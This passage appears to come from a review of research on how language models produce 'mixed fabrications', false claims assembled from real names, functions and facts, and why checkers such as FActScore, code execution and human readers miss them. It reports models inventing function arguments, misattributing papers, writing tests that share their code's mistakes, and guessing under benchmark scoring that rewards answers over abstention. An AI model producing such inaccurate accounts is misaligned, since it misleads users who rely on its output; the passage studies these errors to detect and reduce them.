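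It also leaves out updates that use real methods for the wrong purpose, which Tileria and colleagues count as misuse rather than hallucination. With these and other faults counted, 32 of Qwen2.5's 51 updates were invalid, and the checker would have stopped about 19 of them. That leaves about 13 invalid updates among the 32 that pass, or 41%. For Codestral, 17 of the 32 that pass would be invalid, or 53%. A programmer who trusted every update that passed would be wrong about half the time, even though the checker never raised a false alarm.

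Tileria and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini judge the same updates. For Qwen2.5's code, 67% of its warnings were correct and it found 67% of the hallucinations. For Codestral's, the figures were 50% and 56%. The published results don't separate invented names from real names in the wrong place, so they don't show which kind the judge handled better. The comparison was also uneven because the judge received the signatures of the old and new functions but not the rest of the documentation, and had to rely on its training for all the other methods and constants.

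### What running the code can settle

Running a function usually takes a fraction of a second, far less time than reading a source, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a text. This check also works when the documentation is incomplete, because the program itself determines what the function accepts.

But a run tests only the lines that it reaches. Suppose a model writes this:

```python
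if path.endswith(".jsonc"):
    data = json.loads(text, ignore_comments=True)
else:
    data = json.loads(text)
```

Files ending in `.jsonc` contain JSON with comments. If all the test files end in `.json`, every test passes, and the program crashes the first time a user opens a `.jsonc` file. The result is worse if the program catches the error and continues with a default value, as many programs do. For example, a program that treated any unreadable file as empty would hide the faulty call altogether.

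A test can run the faulty line without revealing the error. Tests that run `url.strip("https://")` on a hundred addresses will all pass if every site's name begins with a letter such as "e" or "g" and every address ends in ".com". The expected results also have to be correct. If the tester copies them from the program's own output, the test will pass with the wrong answer `ot.com`. A model that writes both the code and its tests may make the same mistake in both. Tufano and colleagues list incorrect expected results among the faults they found in AI-generated tests.

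Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that 76.8% of GPT-4's answers on the DS-1000 benchmark ran without an error, but only 47.7% passed the tests. When another model, o3-mini, repaired the answers that had crashed, the share that ran rose by 8.5 percentage points, but the share that passed rose by only 1.6. Not all of these failures involve false claims about functions, since code can also fail because of faulty logic. Still, repairs that only stop a program from crashing may leave it giving wrong results without an error message.

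Sound code can also fail tests. Among the apparent hallucinations that the same researchers examined by hand, 3% to 7% came from mistakes in the tests, and 4% to 16% came from tests that accepted only one of several valid solutions. In two of the three task sets, about a third came from vague instructions, such as a request that mentioned a "dataset" without specifying which of two common formats the function would receive.

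A model that can run code still has to choose informative inputs and draw the right conclusion from the results. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), models queried unfamiliar functions to find out what the functions did. Even the three strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, couldn't do this efficiently, though they almost never invented results they hadn't seen. Smaller models, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, often settled on explanations that contradicted examples they had already seen.

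Some code is also hard to run. Zhuo and colleagues compared their models' answers with the original code because the samples came without the other software they needed to run. Tileria and colleagues designed their checker for fragments that don't form a complete program. Running an unchecked command to test it is dangerous if it deletes files or sends payments, except in a copy of the system where it can do no harm.

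A successful run shows only that a call works with the installed version of a library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give `use_line_collection` as an example of an invented argument to a plotting function in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Earlier versions of Matplotlib did accept it, so the same call is correct, outdated or apparently invented depending on which version the checker consults.

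In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well models handle such changes. They collected 270 recent changes to popular Python libraries and asked 11 models, most of them small and now old, to write an example using each new or altered function. With only a short description of the change, about three quarters of the examples reflected it, and 42.6% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66.4% of the examples that reflected the change ran. Asking the models to reason first or to review their own code raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points. Wrong arguments caused 26.6% of the failures to run, even though the documentation in the prompt listed the right ones.

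## True statements combined into a false account

Each false claim described so far had a part that a careful reader could identify as wrong, such as a finding that isn't in the paper or an argument that the function rejects. A text can also be false when every statement in it passes a support check, because the error lies in how the text combines them. A common method for scoring long answers misses these errors because it splits the text up before checking it.

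### How FActScore works

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) introduced a way to check a text claim by claim and tested it on biographies. One language model splits the text into claims that each state a single fact. Another looks up Wikipedia passages for each claim and judges whether they support it. The score is the share of claims supported, so if Wikipedia supports 15 of a biography's 20 claims, the biography scores 75%. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. Min and colleagues also ran the automated version on 6,500 texts that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand, or about $4 each.

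The score measures only how much of the text is accurate, so a model can raise it by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap.

Because every claim counts equally, the score depends on how finely the model splits the text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that there is no natural point to stop splitting. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but also "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Checking a claim like the last one tests only whether something exists, not whether what the text says about it is supported. The false claim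 that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge would score 0% as a single claim. If the model also extracted "SimpleQA exists" and "SimpleQA covers some kind of knowledge", the same sentence would score 67%.

### Two people with the same name

FActScore also assumes that a text is true if all its claims are true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a counterexample, a biography of Dick Hanley by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023. According to the biography, Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name: a swimmer born in 1936, and a man known for American football who died in 1970. The biography doesn't distinguish between them, so a reader would conclude that one man died in his early thirties.

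Splitting the two dates into separate claims gives "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" and "Dick Hanley died in 1970". Wikipedia supports both. It also supports the other claims in the biography when they are checked in the same way, so the biography scores 100%.

Chiang and Lee compute their corrected score, D-FActScore, by grouping the claims that an uninformed reader would take to be about one person. They then find the Wikipedia page that best fits the group and check every claim in the group against that page alone. Here both dates belong to one group, and each man's page supports only one date, so the score is 1 out of 2.

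In the biography, "died in 1970" is about the swimmer, so it is an ordinary mixed fabrication that gives a real man a false date of death. It looks true only because the splitter removed the context showing which Dick Hanley it was about.

To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages per name and asked for a biography. The passage titles included labels such as "(Swimmer)", which the models could have used to tell people apart. Three experienced fact-checkers assessed 100 biographies from each of three models.

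| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People whose details appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu copied less but was better at keeping facts about different people separate. Both models are now old, but the change in ranking still matters for anyone choosing a score, because a score that checks claims one at a time can favour a model that copies claims accurately but combines them badly.

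D-FActScore is harder to automate. When GPT-3.5 grouped the claims and ChatGPT checked them, the gap between Llama's two scores was 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when people did both. The method also needs a source that can be divided by person. Wikipedia gives each person a page, but a checker using the open web would first have to work out which profiles and articles are about which Dick Hanley.

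The same weakness affects citation recall, the share of sentences supported by their citations. Each sentence can match its own cited page even if the pages are about different people. Chiang and Lee didn't observe this, because the models' citation recall was only 55% to 73%.

D-FActScore also can't detect false links between facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, and no names are confused. Only the "because" is false, and splitting the sentence into separate facts removes it.

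### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from true events told in the wrong order. They started with 1,303 correct summaries of television episodes and literary texts, and made false versions in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini split the summary into separate events in chronological order.
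2. A program shuffled the events by a set amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new account one event at a time, under the instruction that each event happened after the ones before it.

In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the false version, she goes out with John first, which seems to provoke the violence and makes Amy seem partly to blame.

The difficulty depends on how many pairs of events change order. The easiest accounts reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverse 5% to 15%. Ten events make 45 pairs, so the hardest version would reverse between three and six of them. Two people checked 200 of the false accounts and found that, at every level of difficulty, at least 96% had a changed meaning and at least 98% kept the original events intact.

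Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic evaluators, which score a text against its source, could tell the correct summaries from the false ones. The figures below give the chance that an evaluator scores a correct summary above a false one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | atomic claims | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
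| AlignScore | sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | atomic claims and the order of events | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. It used GPT-4o-mini, as the whole-text judge did, so the 14-point gap between them comes from the method. A stronger model wouldn't help, because FActScore gives the same score to any two texts that contain the same atomic claims, whatever their order. Even with a perfect fact-checker, both versions would get full marks.

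AlignScore's small advantage probably has little to do with order either. Its results hardly change as fewer events are moved, but they should get worse if it were detecting the shuffling. A simple count of shared words also stays at about 54% at every level of shuffling. Both may be responding to small wording changes from the rewriting.

Reading the whole text works better, and larger models are better at it. Within the Qwen 3 family, the average rose from 50.9% for the smallest model to 63.5% for the largest. Zheng and colleagues didn't test any of the leading models of the time, and today's may do much better.

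Their own remedy, DoveScore, separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as the number of hearts an octopus has. It checks each claim against the source, and then compares the order of the supported events in the text with their order in the source. The formula is

DoveScore = *α* × *E* × *O* + (1 − *α*) × *D*,

where *α* is the share of claims that are about events, *E* and *D* are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, and *O* is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose the source supports all ten claims in a text, eight of them about events, and the text reverses seven of the 28 pairs of events. Then *O* is 0.75 and the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1, or 80%. FActScore would give the text 100%.

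DoveScore scored 8.6 points higher than the best of the other methods that split the text, but only one point higher than the whole-text judge, and it did slightly worse than the judge on the hardest accounts. The whole-text judge needs a single prompt, while DoveScore needs separate steps to split, check and sort. But DoveScore can show which claim or part of the sequence is wrong. It would still miss a false causal link between two events in the right order, and it has no test for links between descriptive facts, such as the one between Mount Fuji and Tokyo.

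### Claims that carry their context

Making each claim self-contained before checking it can prevent some of these errors. Metropolitansky and Larson's tool, Claimify, removes unverifiable content, resolves ambiguous wording, and then splits each sentence into claims, with any missing context added in square brackets. In the Hanley biography, a claim such as "Dick Hanley [a swimmer born in 1936] died in 1970" would fail a support check, as would "Mike was violent towards Amy [after she went out with John]" in the other example.

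When a text is split into separate claims for checking, it is hard to know how much context each claim should include. In one example, John Smith argues for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the splitter produces "John Smith supports government regulations". Because the claim omits electric vehicles, a checker might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare or AI and wrongly reject it. Missing context can also lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. "Miller has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of President Trump's immigration policies, and a checker might confirm it with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

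Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context often becomes apparent only after the search for evidence. To test a splitter, they therefore compare each claim with a version that contains as much context as possible, and see whether the verdict changes. This requires searching for evidence and judging it at least twice per claim, which is manageable when testing a splitter but a lot of work for everyday checking.

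If Claimify can't settle what a sentence means, it also leaves the whole sentence unchecked, including any parts that are clear. One example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which doesn't make clear whether each company did both. Dropping such sentences avoids a verdict on something the writer may not have meant, but vague writing then gets less scrutiny than precise writing.

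### Requiring every part to pass

In *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), one model does the whole check in its reasoning. It splits a claim into parts, looks for evidence on each part in the source, and labels each one as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The claim passes only if the source supports every part. This is stricter than FActScore, under which a text with one false claim in ten still scores 90%.

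But the rule doesn't test how the parts fit together. It treats a sentence as equivalent to the list of facts it contains, an assumption that fails in the Mount Fuji and Tokyo example. A model given the full sentence may detect the false "because" and list it as a separate part. If the model doesn't list it, the sentence passes.

Eliav and colleagues tested CLATTER on three sets of claims, each with a source text. CLATTER raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Little of the benefit seems to come from splitting the claims. In a smaller test on eight models, telling the models to split claims lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be chance. Adding the third label and the search for evidence brought accuracy to 2.3 points above the starting level.

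The splits also sometimes left out part of the original claim. Two of the researchers examined the reasoning of two models on 40 claims and found such omissions in 5% to 8% of cases. The method also uses much more text per claim than a plain verdict, so it costs more to run.

### Weighing all the evidence together

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) gives each atomic claim a 50% starting probability of being true, and each retrieved passage a high one, such as 99%. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another. A program combines these estimates into a final probability that each claim is true.

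In their example, one passage supports a claim with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9, so the claim's probability falls to 32%. A third passage then contradicts the second, which weakens the case against the claim and raises its probability to 59%.

On 157 biographies with human labels, FactReasoner had an F1 score of 0.83 with the two larger models tested, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for FActScore. The improvement came from comparing each claim with all the passages, including those retrieved for other claims. Adding the links between passages made almost no difference, because most of those passages agreed with each other. On four sets of answers without human labels, where nobody could measure accuracy directly, FactReasoner's results were similar to its competitors'.

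The full version needs many more calls to a language model. A typical biography in the test had 31 claims, with up to three passages retrieved for each. With 93 different passages, comparing every claim with every passage would take 2,883 calls, and comparing the passages with one another would add more than 8,000. FActScore would need about 31. The real number would be lower because the program removes duplicate passages. Leaving out the comparisons between passages would avoid most of the calls with little loss.

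FactReasoner drops FActScore's assumption that the source never contradicts itself, but it keeps the assumption that true claims make a true text, because it doesn't link the claims in an answer to each other. If the passages support both facts about Mount Fuji and Tokyo, both get a high probability, whether the text joins them with "and" or "because".

Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2026) check these links directly by comparing the relation between two events in a claim with the relation between the matching events in the evidence. If the claim presents one event as the cause of another, the evidence has to connect them in the same way. This check would catch the false "because", but a true causal claim could also fail if the retrieved evidence mentioned both events without connecting them. In *LOREFACT*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that most fact-checking research verifies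 individual facts and overlooks the logic that connects them.

### False and misleading

No splitting method described here guarantees that a true text yields only true parts, or that a text is true when all its parts are. The first condition fails when a splitter takes "the trial showed a benefit" from "with more patients, the trial would have shown a benefit". The second fails in the Mount Fuji example.

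In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed formal methods for fact-checking, meaning methods whose results a second program can verify, and looked for an accepted criterion of this kind. They found none in the 121 works they reviewed, which run to the end of August 2026, though one may still exist. As a first step towards a criterion, they suggest stating the property in a logic that works directly on ordinary sentences and testing whether existing splitters satisfy it.

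Even if splitting a text into claims preserved its truth, it might lose what the text implies. Kekatos and colleagues take up a distinction from Chan and colleagues between false claims, which state something untrue, and misleading ones, which lead readers to infer something untrue. The sentence about Mount Fuji is false because it states a cause that doesn't exist. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by their SimpleQA scores alone is only misleading, because it leaves out how often each model declined to answer. Making its claims more self-contained wouldn't reveal that omission.

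Some accounts in MontageLie are close to the line between a fabrication and a misleading arrangement of true statements. An account that says Mike was violent "after" Amy went out with John is false. One that only mentions the outing first doesn't state the order, though most readers will assume the events happened in the order they are told. By the definition used here, only the account with "after" contains a fabrication, but both give the same false impression of Amy.

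Kekatos and colleagues accept that misleading claims are a real limit on formal methods, because professional fact-checkers are expected to catch such claims. Their examples include a genuine quotation without the sentence that qualified it, and a real statistic applied to the wrong population. A checker has to consider the claim, the evidence and the context together to catch these, but current tools for certifying a checker's reliability don't take all three as input. The problem is smaller for arithmetic. They cite VeriFin, which uses a logic solver to check financial claims against companies' filed figures. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

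## Why language models make these errors

When a model lacks a detail about a real paper, it could omit the detail or mark it as unknown. An explanation of mixed fabrications therefore has to cover both why the detail is missing and why the model supplies a false one instead. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms, and several may contribute to the same error.

### Familiar names can switch off refusal

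In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of signals called features, to look for features that were active on one group of names but not the other.

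They found one feature that was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active on made-up counterparts such as "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". The same two features worked for all four subjects, so they seem to track whether a name is familiar, regardless of the subject.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's answers by changing their strength while the model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's influence from the model, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The features also affected how the model recalls facts. Some of its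 components use the name in a question to retrieve facts linked to it, and strengthening the unknown-name feature weakened this step even for famous names.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. A group of "can't answer" features is active in chats by default, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because the name was unfamiliar. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

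The same study traced a mixed fabrication. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. The model declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name had activated several of the features that a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly, the model eventually declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. The mechanism resembles an existence check inside the model, because it responds to whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has the requested fact.

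The Karpathy example is a single case, and Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to change the features by large amounts, and strengthening the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues left out names for which Gemma got exactly one fact right. Mixed fabrications may be especially common for such names, because the model has learned only a little about them.

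Not every model declines to answer by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, though it got two thirds of them wrong. This model seems to answer by default, so there is no default refusal for a familiar name to switch off, and a recent date in the question seems to trigger refusal. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers train a model after it has learned from raw text.

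Kazei also strengthened the internal signal for refusal on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. At the highest setting, every answer opened with a refusal phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Making the model start with those words had about the same effect. Weakening the signal turned most refusals into wrong answers but left nearly all correct answers intact. The signal therefore controls how an answer opens and has little effect on whether the model has the fact.

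Kazei found no feature that marked Qwen's wrong answers as wrong. But in *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced most of the internal difference between Gemma 2 9B's true and false answers to a small set of features. Both results may be right, since the studies used different models and methods.

### Names are common and details are rare

A model can recognise a name and still lack facts about it, because names appear in far more texts than most details do. Fan and colleagues proposed this explanation for errors about papers and software functions. It fits the BibTeX test described earlier, in which models got far more details right for highly cited papers than for recent ones.

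Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why rare facts lead to errors. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where a model can't work out one person's from everyone else's. If many of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The share that appear once therefore estimates how much the model has missed, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

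For a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, the error rate on such facts is very likely to be at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how poorly the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Ordinary training tends to make *δ* small.

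Suppose the training text states 100 million birthdays, all correctly, and 20 million of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then *s* is 20%. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%. If *δ* is close to zero, at least 18% of the birthdays that the model produces will be wrong, even though it never saw a wrong one.

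A wrong birthday for a real person is a mixed fabrication. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in the autumn. The mathematics is the same for an obscure person as for a famous person whose birthday is obscure, but only the famous person's name would seem familiar.

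A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, and later training could teach it to do so, so the formula doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are scored discourages declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points more on average than declining.

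Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. (Their paper says two, but their formula gives three.) A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points on average, so declining is better. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average.

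Penalising mistakes can also change which model scores higher. On the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-4o scores 38.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 28.9% if only correct answers count. If each mistake costs one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%, GPT-4o scores −22.6 per 100 questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2. A developer who trained models to do well on the first score would favour the model that guesses more. This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under the two scoring rules to compare how often they made things up.

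Fan and colleagues ran a separate test relevant to the difference between mixed and complete fabrication. They used the same templates to write short questions about invented artworks and papers and about obscure real ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. There were 50 questions of each type.

Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented titles don't appear in the training data, whereas obscure real ones appear just often enough to prompt a guess. This explanation is consistent with the features found in Gemma and Claude, but nobody examined the models' internal features during this test. The questions also supplied the invented names, so the test measures whether a model accepts a false name, not how often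 it makes one up.

### Common associations displace rare ones

Rarity explains why a model lacks a detail, but not why it substitutes a particular false one. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) propose that a common association can override a rarer one, so that the model ignores part of the question. When they asked OLMo, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men. They counted 431 links between AI scientists and men in the training text, and none between AI scientists and women.

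To test the idea, they trained several models on made-up facts, which the models couldn't have learned before. They gave each model between 10 and 100 examples of a common pattern for every example of a rare one. They measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare question, relative to how often it answered the common question correctly. On questions about when events happened, this rate rose from 45.7% to 70.5% for Llama-2-7B as the imbalance grew from 10:1 to 100:1. For Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, it rose from 16.5% to 26.3%. The training data always included the rare fact, so its absence can't explain the errors.

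In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and found that the error rate rose by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in the imbalance between common and rare examples. The rate rose in the same way when the distinguishing word made up a smaller part of the question. For example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". Only the word "singer" in that prompt points away from the country's leader.

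This mechanism could explain why Claude credited Karpathy with a famous deep-learning paper instead of an obscure one. It would also fit the finding that real researchers named on invented references tend to be unusually prolific. But neither case tests the idea, because a model that made the most plausible guess would also choose famous papers and prolific authors.

Both papers report that larger models make more of these errors, but the evidence is mixed. In one of the 2024 experiments, which used random sequences of words, the average error rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for the largest, which has more than 17 times as many parameters. At the 100:1 imbalance, however, the smallest model had a slightly higher error rate than the largest (95.8% against 92.7%). These experiments gave every model the same small set of facts. Larger commercial models can store more facts,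 and in HALLUHARD they made fewer errors than smaller models from the same family.

The 2025 paper also tests a remedy that compares the model's predictions with and without each distinguishing word, then gives more weight to what that word contributes. This improved results by 13% to 28% on three sets of questions without further training, which supports the idea that the model had information it wasn't using. The remedy can't help when the right detail was never in the training data.

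### Confusion between retrieved sources

Models that search the web may also find a true statement in one document and credit it to another. The evidence for this is good. The BibTeX test found details taken from other papers. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors of research systems and found that the systems often lost or misplaced citations for statements their material supported.

The cause is less certain. Onweller and colleagues suggest that agents lose track of which fact came from which passage. That fits the measured drop in support as agents run more searches, but longer reports with more specific claims could produce the same drop. Unreadable PDFs are another possible cause, since a model that can't read a paper may make up its details without mixing it up with another source.

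The overshadowing experiments suggest one way a model might mix up its sources. Two papers on the same subject share much of their wording, and often only a title or link distinguishes them. If a short distinguishing phrase is easy to overlook in retrieved text, as it was in training, the model could attribute a finding to the wrong paper. This is conjecture, because the experiments tested facts that models learned in training, not documents they read while answering.

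Researchers could test directly for confusion between sources by giving a model a set of passages, each containing one unique fact, and asking for a fixed number of cited claims. They could then repeat the test with more passages, or with passages that are more alike. If a wrongly cited fact appeared in another passage, the model had swapped sources, and if it appeared in none, the model had invented it. None of the studies described here included this test, so they don't show how much of the loss in support comes from confusion between sources.

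### What would reduce mixed fabrications

The four explanations imply different effects of common remedies on mixed fabrications. The table lists these predictions, though the studies weren't designed to test most of them.

| Explanation | Larger models | More retrieval | Declining more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names switch off refusal | unclear: more names are familiar, but more facts are known | fewer, if the text contains the detail | little change if only unfamiliar names trigger refusal |
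| Details are rare | fewer | fewer, if the model reads the full source | fewer, if the model can judge each detail |
| Common associations displace rare ones | no change, or more | fewer, unless the common association overrides the text | little change if the wrong answer seems certain |
| Retrieved sources get mixed up | unclear | more | little change, because the fact itself is real |

Larger models should produce fewer entirely false fabrications because they have learned more real names. Whether mixed fabrications also become rarer depends on whether the models' knowledge of details improves as much as their knowledge of names. The HALLUHARD results by model size don't show whether this happens, because they combine bad references with unsupported claims. Larger models could make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of those errors could be mixed fabrications.

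The evidence on **retrieval** is clearer. In HALLUHARD, search improved the references of both models tested with it, but only Claude Opus 4.5 also became much better at describing what it cited. The rarity explanation predicts this result if search always supplies names but only sometimes supplies readable details. Retrieving more documents could increase mixed fabrications if confusion between sources is a major cause, but giving the model the full text of one relevant source should reduce them under all four explanations.

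In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied **abstention**, or declining to answer, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its highest score for any word that would begin an answer with its highest score for any word that would begin a refusal. The higher score matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases.

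The scores showed that the models had partly detected when a question was unanswerable, but on average they still favoured answering 27% of such questions. Components in earlier layers of the network pushed towards answering, and the components that pushed towards refusal acted later and were often too weak to reverse that push. Making the refusal components up to 1,000 times stronger barely reduced the wrong decisions to answer. A small separate program that used the activity of both groups of components raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5.

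This suggests that models could decline more accurately than they do, perhaps about real things as well as invented ones. In the test of obscure items, GPT-5.2 declined considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on real but little-known items, though DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning. A model's confidence in its own wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In Kazei's test of Qwen, the average probability per word fragment was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with so much overlap that this measure couldn't reliably separate them.

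Deciding whether to give or withhold a whole answer also doesn't suit most mixed fabrications, which have one false detail among several true ones. Suppose a sentence about a paper contains four independent details, three with a 95% chance of being right and one with a 40% chance. The whole sentence has only a 34% chance of being right, so a model with a 75% threshold would omit it, including the three details that are probably correct. If the model could assess each detail separately, it could omit only the doubtful one, and the remaining sentence would have an 86% chance of being right.

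## Why readers and automated judges accept these errors

Mixed fabrications pass an existence check because it doesn't cover the false part. People and language models can read the whole claim, but experiments on both suggest that they often accept it when enough of its details fit.

### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people say "two", even if they know the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson described this mistake, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. The question resembles a mixed fabrication because Moses and the ark both appear in the Bible, but the link between them is false.

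Erickson and Mattson asked four such questions and told participants that some might be unanswerable. Participants still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time, even though they knew the relevant facts, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). The rate fell to 26.5% when participants judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" true or false. It ranged from 24% to 35% in the experiments Reder and Kusbit published in 1991, according to a table in *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002).

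*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarizes Reder and Kusbit's tests of several explanations for why people answer questions that contain a wrong name. Participants told to ignore such errors answered faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to report them. If people had noticed the errors and answered anyway to be helpful, reporting them should have been easier than ignoring them. Participants also spent at least as long on the wrong names they missed as on those they caught, which suggests they hadn't skipped over them. Studying the facts beforehand made answers faster and more accurate but didn't help participants notice the wrong names, which suggests they hadn't missed them because they couldn't recall the facts.

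The remaining explanation was partial matching, in which a reader compares the question with what they remember and accepts it if the two overlap enough. Moses, a biblical leader, is close enough to Noah to pass, but the illusion disappears when the question names Nixon instead. In a Dutch experiment that Büttner lists, people missed 29% of closely related wrong names but only 16% of less related ones.

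### Money, suspicion and expertise

Paying people to be accurate helps only a little. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong detail, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. Without payment for accuracy, the students fell for 48% of the faulty questions. When each right answer earned 30 cents and each wrong one cost 30 cents, they fell for 40%.

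Making people more suspicious can also make them reject more sound questions. Kamas and colleagues had participants study the true facts first, with either the name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals") or the answer ("Noah took TWO animals"). Participants who had seen the name in capitals missed fewer wrong names (24% against 33%), but they also gave slightly fewer right answers to sound questions. The two groups did not differ significantly on a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of question apart. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found a similar trade-off when the print was hard to read, with people noticing more errors but answering fewer sound questions correctly.

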